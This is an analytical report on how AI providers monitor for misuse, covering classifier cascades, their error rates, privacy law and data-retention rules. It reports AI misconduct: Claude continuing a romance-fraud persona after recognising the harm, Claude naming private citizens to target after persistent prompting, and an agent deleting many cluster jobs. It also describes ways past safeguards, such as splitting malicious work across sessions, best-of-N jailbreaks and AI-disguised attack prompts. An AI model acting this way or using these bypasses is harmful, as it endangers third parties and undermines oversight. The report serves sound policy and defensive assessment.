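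Some misuse emerges only across one user's sessions. In an Iranian case involving malware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that surface only over many requests. Its published cases only partly support this, because a single act, such as copying the contents of someone else's mailbox, can already look suspicious, though a security tester might have permission to do it. The longer record mainly helps distinguish an attack from authorised testing and reveal the scale.

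A longer record may also come too late to prevent harm. One of the extortion groups went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Analysing the logs the next day might lead to a ban and a warning to the victim, but it could not have prevented that theft. The aim of monitoring therefore needs to include a time limit.

The dating fraud was the hardest to detect from the conversations alone. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Claude's reasoning identified the harm in only a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, and even then Claude continued. Much of the evidence of fraud was outside the chats, such as in the studio's advertising, which presented the service as fully human. Reading more chats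 would also have exposed more of the victims' private conversations, and some victims had written about serious illness without knowing they were talking to Claude.

Romance scams recur in these reports. Anthropic's August report (2025) describes a scam bot, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several more scams. A provider may see only part of such an operation, because even if it stored everything, it would not see what happened on a competitor's service. The dating studio used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of misusers who work with several models.

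Stolen credentials are a different problem because the thief appears to be a legitimate customer. Usage records might reveal the theft without anyone examining content, for example by showing a sudden rise in requests, and the customer can check whether the activity is its own. This would not always work. The activist in the table, for example, mixed the attacks with the key owners' normal traffic.

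Information from outside can narrow a provider's search. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Following up a tip about one account intrudes on far fewer people than searching every account, but it depends on an outsider noticing the operation first.

### Alternatives to monitoring

A provider can also try to remove the model's ability to help with the misuse, try to make it refuse, or restrict who can use it. Each approach has drawbacks for honest users.

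Trained refusals intrude least on privacy, but a persistent user can get past them. In one case linked to Chinese police, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then after further prompting named ten private citizens to target. Without monitoring, the provider would not know that someone was still trying. Refusals also hinder honest users whose questions resemble an attacker's, as those of security testers and virologists often do. Anthropic deliberately limited its biology classifier to known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, which is why the venom research went largely unblocked. A model that refused all such work would also refuse to help people developing painkillers.

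Another option is to remove dangerous material from training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
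| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts removed only about a tenth of the model's successes, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Hacking draws on general programming skill, so much larger cuts would probably make the model worse at ordinary coding. Programmers seem to have lost little so far, since K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. But people who test their own software for flaws lose some of the same help that attackers do.

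Vetted access gives risky capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work. Vetting requires more personal information, but only from people who want those capabilities. It is likely to be hardest on honest users without a well-known employer, such as independent researchers. Monitoring is still needed, because someone could steal a vetted user's credentials. Anthropic lists some data retention as a necessary part of such a programme.

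The bluntest measure is to hold back the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a training delay in November 2026. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues for slowing AI development enough to make it safe, but not for stopping it. A delay doesn't intrude on anyone's conversations, but it makes every honest user wait for what the new model would offer. It also does nothing about misuse of models already on sale. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. A delay can give a company time to build better safeguards, but it is temporary, so the question of monitoring returns once the model is released.

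Providers can combine these measures, so an assessor should ask what monitoring adds once the others are in place. If refusals already stop 90 of every 100 requests for malware, and monitoring on its own would catch 95, the case for monitoring depends on how many of the remaining ten it would catch. Refusals already stop most of the 95.

### If misusers can go elsewhere

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that monitoring is suitable, since anyone can download, run and modify them. When people run one on their own computers, no provider receives their prompts, and the developer cannot recall the model.

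Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Open-weight models also often have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

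A critic could conclude that monitoring mainly burdens honest users, while determined misusers leave. Several of Anthropic's cases support this. One customer used Claude to build a platform for Mali's intelligence service that surveilled about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the customer. The Yemeni missile group had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days of being banned, and used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

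Serious hacking no longer requires a monitored model either. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The Decoder reports that AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open-weight models, but also recognises benefits such as private hosting, which sends no data back to a provider. Overly intrusive monitoring may therefore also push people with legitimate secrets towards models with weaker safeguards.

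Supporters of monitoring can reply that the remaining gap matters most for the hardest attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a test of developing software exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average. A lead of even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws before the same capability is freely available. The lead may not last much longer than that, given how far K3.1 Pro improved on K3 in Moonshot's own test.

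Misusers' behaviour also suggests that closed models still offer them something. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it. People would have little reason to do this if a free download served them equally well, although stolen access to a closed model is also free and requires no hardware.

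Restricting someone to a weaker model can by itself reduce harm. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Some aims hardly depend on what other models can do. Closing a stolen account protects its owner even if the thief moves elsewhere. The value of monitoring for threats of violence depends on what the person reveals, not on how capable the model is.

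Monitoring is suitable for many aims, but how much harm it prevents varies widely. The case for monitoring is weaker for romance scams, because scammers can also use open-weight models to write convincing messages. A provider can still claim to keep such scams off its own service, but it should not count every banned scammer as a fraud prevented.

For hacking and biology, the justification for storing conversations depends partly on the provider's model being ahead of open-weight models, and that lead may last only months. If a provider stores conversations because its model can do something no open-weight model can, it should name that capability and regularly test the latest open-weight models for it. Once one of them can do the same, the provider has to justify the storage again, based on the smaller amount of harm it still prevents.

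## Screening by automated classifiers alone

The least intrusive kind of monitoring is real-time screening. Software scores each exchange as it happens, and the provider blocks a few but keeps no copy for anyone to read. A provider has to justify anything more intrusive by what it adds to this screening, so an assessor needs to know how much misuse the screening catches and how many harmless users it blocks.

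### How the classifiers work together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used two classifiers. The input classifier scored the user's prompt, and the output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it, updating the score after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score rose above a set threshold, the system cut the answer off.

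To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but ruled out help with purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model then wrote sample conversations of both kinds. The team also got ordinary harmless text from contractors instead of from Anthropic's users. A provider can therefore build such a classifier without training it on its customers' conversations.

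This design was weak because neither classifier scored the prompt and the answer together, and each can look harmless without the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer in light of the prompt. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both systems, the new one had less than half the old one's rate of serious bypasses. It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to score every answer.

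A cheaper first stage brought the cost down. When a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, which researchers call its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each one by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does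 not stop an answer.

The finished system is a cascade:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score stays low, nothing more happens. In a month-long trial on real traffic, about 94.5% of exchanges ended here.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for the task.
4. The system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

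The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for hacking, in which a probe sends anything that appears related to cybersecurity to the second stage. When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

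### Refusals, recall and cost

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) with the classifiers and 14% without them. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, all focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

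| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of ordinary requests refused | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in the first row, which comes from their own version of the older design. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third and the cost of screening fell by more than 96%. If the older design still adds about a quarter to the cost of running a model, the new one adds less than 1%, so a provider can hardly argue that real-time screening is too expensive. The bypass rates are less certain because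 they are based on thirteen discoveries for the first design and two, five and one for the next three. The newer designs appear harder to bypass than the oldest, but there are too few discoveries to rank the newer ones against each other.

Refusal rates on all traffic also don't show who gets refused. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give a more revealing breakdown in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect hacking requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. Both scored the user's messages but not the model's answers. Unlike Anthropic's team in 2025, they trained the probes partly on real user traffic, with personal information removed.

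| Type of prompt | Error | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
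| Attack requests disguised by another AI model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's recall is about 91% on plain attack requests, but only 74% when the malice emerges gradually and 58% when another model has disguised it. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some test prompts are mislabelled, but consider the problem far from solved. They also tried a cascade that passes low scores, flags high ones and sends the cases in between to Flash. It made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google now runs misuse probes in Gemini.

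The newest system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with a model, need careful reading on classifier performance. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of the share of harmful hacking requests they catch, so that test can no longer show where they fail. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than Claude Opus 5's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran without the classifiers it uses in production. Those results show how well OpenAI trained the model to refuse, so an assessor should not count them as evidence about monitoring.

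When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the fallback triggers in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and Anthropic set them cautiously. A session can also contain many requests. If each session contains 50 requests, and each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering the fallback, the fallback will trigger in about 5% of sessions. To compare two providers, an assessor needs both rates per request or both per session.

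### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless conversation in a thousand.

- It flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations.
- It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones.
- Precision is 95 out of 100,095, or just under 0.1%.

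Now add a second stage that has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it receives.

- It keeps about 86 of the 95 true flags.
- It keeps about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones.
- Precision rises to 86 out of 1,086, or nearly 8%.

The second stage removes 99% of the false flags but misses about nine more harmful conversations, so about 14 of the original 100 get through. Whether a precision of 8% is good enough depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Giving 1,000 harmless users a weaker answer may be acceptable if it stops 86 serious attempts, but banning those users would not be.

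This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that a conversation misclassified by the first is no more likely than any other to be misclassified by the second. In practice, both stages will probably make errors on the same kinds of conversations, because in Google's figures the probe and Flash both do well on ordinary coding requests and much worse on harmless security questions. If the first stage's false flags are mostly security questions, the relevant error rate for the second stage is its rate on those questions, which for Flash was 14%.

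| Share of the 100,000 false flags that the second stage keeps | False flags left | True flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 86 | 7.9% |
| 14% (Flash's rate on security questions) | 14,000 | 86 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 86 | 0.17% |
| 100% (the second stage repeats every error) | 100,000 | 86 | 0.09% |

Correlation among misses has the opposite effect. In this example the system acts only if both stages flag a conversation, so it misses a harmful one if either stage does. If the second stage's misses include the five that the first stage missed, the system catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 86.

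Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, which gives little evidence about whether the two stages would both wrongly flag a nurse's question about an overdose. A provider should therefore measure the second stage's false positive rate on the harmless conversations that the first stage sends to it.

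Real systems may also flag more requests than the example assumes. At 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals. If only 100 of the day's requests were seriously harmful, precision could not exceed 0.2%, even with perfect recall.

### Whether scanning intrudes if nobody reads the text

People have long disagreed about whether a computer can invade anyone's privacy. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, argued in 2005 that it cannot, and that sifting by machine protects privacy by keeping most private material away from intelligence officers. OpenAI reasons similarly when it presents automated review as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), on the grounds that its staff never have access to the content.

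The argument that automated screening intrudes little is stronger for chatbots than it was for phone calls. A phone company can carry a call without analysing it, but a model has to process a message to answer it, and a probe adds only a little computation on the results. A classifier may also disclose very little. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that police may have a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop without suspicion of drugs, because the sniff reveals only contraband, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. A provider could make the same argument for a classifier that reports only weapons work.

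The comparison with the dog has two weaknesses. A dog reacts only to a smell, whereas a classifier has to interpret what someone writes. The comparison also depends on alerts usually being right. At a precision of 8%, 92 of every 100 alerts concern someone who has done nothing seriously wrong, and the provider still learns something about that person from each alert.

Automated screening can also have the same consequences as human review. OpenAI can decide on enforcement based on the narrow signal it receives from Private Safety Processing. A customer who loses access because of that signal may take little comfort in knowing that no employee read the prompts.

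A further objection is that users cannot see what the software is looking for. Anthropic can aim its classifiers at new threats by rewriting their constitution, which Sharma and colleagues count as an advantage. This is useful when a new kind of weapon appears, but a provider could use the same method to look for people organising a strike. Users who suspect this may stop asking certain questions, even if no person reads their messages.

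European law treats automated scanning as an intrusion, but a lesser one than human review. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception by intelligence agencies, the European Court of Human Rights held that the interference with privacy grows as the process moves from collection to automated searching to reading by an analyst. The Court did not consider the initial interception a particularly significant interference if the agency immediately discards the material. The GDPR's necessity requirement also applies to automated processing with no human involvement.

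This graduated view suits AI screening. A score that is deleted along with a harmless request intrudes very little on the person who wrote it, although the provider scores everyone's requests. The intrusion grows if the provider keeps the score, attaches it to an account or uses it to change how the service treats that person. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a change in treatment, in which GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The flag can affect those users without any employee reading their later messages. An assessor should therefore ask where each score goes and how long its effects last, as well as who can read the text.

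### What a single exchange cannot show

Screening would have some limits even if classifiers never misread the text. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The high-risk group includes breaking into systems and writing code to exploit flaws, which security testers do for a living. According to Anthropic, the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Users cannot prove in a prompt that they have permission, so Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the whole group until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

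Real-time screening can detect some intentions that emerge slowly. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the intention, though the whole conversation may. A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages again with each new one, so a classifier can score the whole conversation without the provider keeping an extra copy. However, the classifier cannot connect separate conversations or accounts, which is how some of the misuse in Anthropic's case reports became visible. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, but it requires keeping at least those signals.

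A classifier also detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so a separate classifier would have to catch a dating scam.

Screening without storing conversations also makes errors hard to count, because nobody can check whether a block was justified once the exchange is deleted. Anthropic says it requires 30-day storage partly to identify and reduce false positives. But less intrusive methods can also measure errors. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic and had a language model judge which sessions were purely defensive. A provider can also test its classifiers on conversations written by contractors, and count successful complaints. The need to measure false positives may therefore justify keeping a sample of conversations, but it is a weak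 reason for keeping them all.

### Who bears the errors

False positives fall mainly on people whose honest work resembles misuse, which is partly the provider's choice. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their probes, they gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests counted as much as 25 extra points on security questions. This weighting is defensible because ordinary requests are far more common, but it places most of the burden on security staff and students.

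Anthropic makes a similar choice with what it calls a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad.

The margin grew again after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out software flaws that it should not have discussed. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The new classifier therefore inconvenienced programmers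 while probably doing little to stop attackers, and Anthropic may have added it more to satisfy the government than to improve security.

Classifier blocking affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. This cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. People asking about lab results or studying for exams can now mostly use the full model, but virologists, toxicologists and drug developers still get the weaker one for much of their work.

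Whether a broad classifier is necessary can change within weeks. In June, Anthropic did not have the narrower classifier, and its alternative to the broad one was to delay the release by weeks or months. Once the narrower one worked, the broad one would have been very hard to defend. A provider that launches with a broad classifier should therefore set a date for reviewing it.

Some errors also make it harder for outsiders to check the provider. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, it sent every prompt to Opus 4.8.

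A false positive does more damage if the user doesn't know about it. Fable 5 tells users when a fallback occurs, but Anthropic initially hid some of its other interventions. Willison (2026), under a headline warning that users would never know, quotes the model's system card on limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests related to building frontier language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later statement in which Anthropic apologised and called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". The company added that people can work around visible safeguards more easily, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Users are probably still better off with visible safeguards, because they can rephrase a blocked request, complain or use another product, whereas they may rely on an answer if they don't know it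 was deliberately weakened.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that business customers depend on these safeguards but don't operate them, and that Anthropic sets their scope and sensitivity without any real public governance. A hospital can apply for special access for its researchers, but it cannot adjust the threshold itself.

Missed misuse harms different people, many of whom have never used the service. In the worked example, about 14 seriously harmful conversations get through every day. Victims of a cyberattack will rarely learn that a chatbot helped the attacker, so complaints will not reveal these errors. The provider has to estimate how often they occur by regularly trying to get misuse past its own classifiers.

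## Deciding whether to keep conversations, and for how long

A provider has to keep some data after each answer to compare a user's requests over several days or to connect several accounts. An assessor should ask the provider to justify both the storage and its duration, because evidence that stored conversations are useful doesn't show how long they stay useful.

### What storage adds

The main benefit of keeping conversations is that providers can link requests across them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

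Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small changes to the same prompt until the model answers one of them. A classifier that checks only the successful version may let it through, but the failed versions alongside it would be good grounds for suspicion. This example doesn't support a long retention window, because a script can send hundreds of prompts in minutes. A day's storage would probably be enough, and a count of blocked requests per account might work without storing any text.

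Anthropic has a better argument for longer storage when thieves use a customer's account or API key to attack that customer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the document of that name, the company has seen such attacks and caught several only by examining many requests over time. Because customers are the victims of these attacks, some may want longer storage.

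Stored text also helps with investigations. The same summary describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to check. A provider investigating a ZDR customer's account also lacks a record of what happened.

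A third use is running new classifiers on old conversations. Anthropic needed to do this after it discovered that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on chats by outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered 133 million chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the classifiers had also turned off the record of flags, so only the transcripts could show what the roughly 50,000 contractors had asked. Anthropic had a language model check the transcripts it still held. The model flagged 62 that were not deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

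If Anthropic had kept conversations for only 30 days, it could have checked only about the last month of that traffic. But the case only weakly supports storing customers' conversations, because these were contractors' work chats. A routine test of whether the classifiers were running would also have found the fault much sooner.

Each use has a less intrusive substitute that the provider should consider before keeping the full text of everything.

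| Use | Less intrusive option | What the provider would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests | Keep scores or short summaries and delete the text | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Investigating a flag | Start keeping an account's text at its first flag | Everything before the flag |
| Testing a new classifier | Keep a random sample | Nearly all of the rare misuse |

A provider that keeps only a small sample of conversations loses most of the harmful ones. Suppose one conversation in a million is seriously harmful and the provider keeps 1% of 300 million conversations. The sample contains 3 million conversations, including about three of the roughly 300 harmful ones. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless users, but it is almost useless for finding attackers whom an earlier classifier missed.

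### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required all prompts and outputs on both to be stored for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they could keep ZDR on older models.

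Forrester points out that the requirement overrides zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. However, storage starts only when a customer turns it on for the part of its account that will use the new models. Those models are unavailable there until it does, so customers had to choose between the best model and zero retention.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the rule applies to. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It may add any model whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and would create elevated risk if misused. The page doesn't specify a test score that would put a model on the list, or a condition for removing one, such as open-weight models catching up.

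Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is that espionage, data extortion and some jailbreaks become visible only across many requests. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the company also wants the data to refine its classifiers, but not to train its models. Anthropic calls the rule a conservative approach, and it is largely a precaution, since almost all the misuse in Anthropic's (2026) report on disrupted activity involved older models, on which customers can still have ZDR. The published cases are therefore indirect evidence for the rule, though that doesn't make it unreasonable, because a more capable model could do more damage.

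Anthropic loosened its deletion terms soon after the launch. On the original page, which the Hacker News user lebovic shared in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic promised to delete data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. By July, Anthropic had replaced the exception for safety investigations with one for anything its automated systems had flagged. That could cover far more conversations, because a flag needs only a high score and is often a false positive, whereas someone usually has to decide that a case deserves an investigation.

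Anthropic's list of covered models still used the narrower wording in November. It also gave the retention period as "at least 30 days", but a user's privacy depends on the maximum. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged interactions on these models for up to two years. An assessor should ask for the maximum period for ordinary conversations, the maximum for flagged ones, and the share of conversations in each group.

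AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon stores text from Bedrock, its service for running AI models, for up to 30 days and may review it, but does not share it with Anthropic. Amazon can therefore link requests on its own service, but neither company can use the text to connect an attacker's requests on Bedrock with the same person's requests on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic has accepted this gap, which makes it harder to argue that it must hold the data itself.

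Anthropic also published a technical white paper on the risks to the stored data and the privacy controls around it. Its help page pointed to the paper in June and July, but the current version doesn't. Anyone assessing the rule should ask Anthropic for the paper and check whether it justifies the length of the retention period. The help pages don't justify it, and the company's September announcement of customer-held logs says only that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time".

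### What the rule cost

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, did not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. In July, JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* was still warning companies in medicine, finance and law about the storage.

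A shorter window would not have satisfied all of these customers. The ARC Prize Foundation's questions would still be on someone else's servers from the first day. Companies told Anthropic that whenever they add a firm that holds sensitive data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts, and they would have to do this whether the data was stored for seven days or 30. For such customers, whether data is stored matters more than for how long. Ordinary consumers gain more from a shorter window, because the provider stores their chats anyway.

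Anthropic's original page carried endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. These endorsements are poor evidence that the companies wanted Anthropic to hold the data. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relayed a Bloomberg report that Databricks was among the early testers of OpenAI's alternative. In September, Stripe welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own cloud storage. Even so, both companies may well think monitoring over time is valuable.

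In the risk report it published on 14 August, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios. It still considered the storage essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. A company that expects to lose business over a rule probably believes in it, so the admission suggests that the safety argument was not a pretext, though it is not evidence that the storage catches attackers.

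OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it reaffirmed ZDR for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal read this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. On 1 September Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR until its system of customer-held logs was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away after pressure from businesses.

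The headline goes too far, because 30 days is still the default. The exemption covers eligible customers' internal business applications, some products built on Claude may extend it to their own customers, and Anthropic can withdraw it. But the exemption weakens the claim that the storage is essential. For some customers, Anthropic has judged that real-time classifiers and its knowledge of who they are provide enough protection for a few months. Anthropic could fairly say that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone, but thieves could steal the bank's credentials, and that risk is one of Anthropic's main reasons for storing data.

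### How long providers keep conversations

How long data is kept varies more by type of data than by company. The table gives the longest retention period for each type, based on companies' own pages, Christakis's survey of five consumer chatbots, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Type of data | Service | Longest period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs under ZDR | OpenAI API | None, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI, August 2026 |
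| Chats the user deletes | ChatGPT | 30 days, with exceptions | ConductAtlas, July 2026 |
| Chats the user deletes | Claude, consumer | 30 days | ConductAtlas, May 2026 |
| Chats with training off | Claude, consumer | 30 days | Christakis, February 2026 |
| All prompts and outputs | Fable and Mythos, business | 30 days or more by default | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| All prompts and outputs | Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | 30 days | AWS, October 2026 |
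| Flagged prompts and outputs | Fable and Mythos | 2 years | CX Today, 2026 |
| Chats that people have reviewed | Longest of five chatbots | 3 years after the user deletes them | Christakis, February 2026 |
| Chats with training on | Claude, consumer | 5 years, unless the user deletes them sooner | Christakis, February 2026 |
| Safety scores | Longest of five chatbots | 7 years | Christakis, February 2026 |

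Thirty days is a common retention period for both consumer chats and business logs, and for both weaker and stronger models. OpenAI's default for API logs is also 30 days. If each company had based the period on its own record of attacks, the results would probably vary more. The number looks like an industry convention, which may be convenient but doesn't justify keeping conversations that long.

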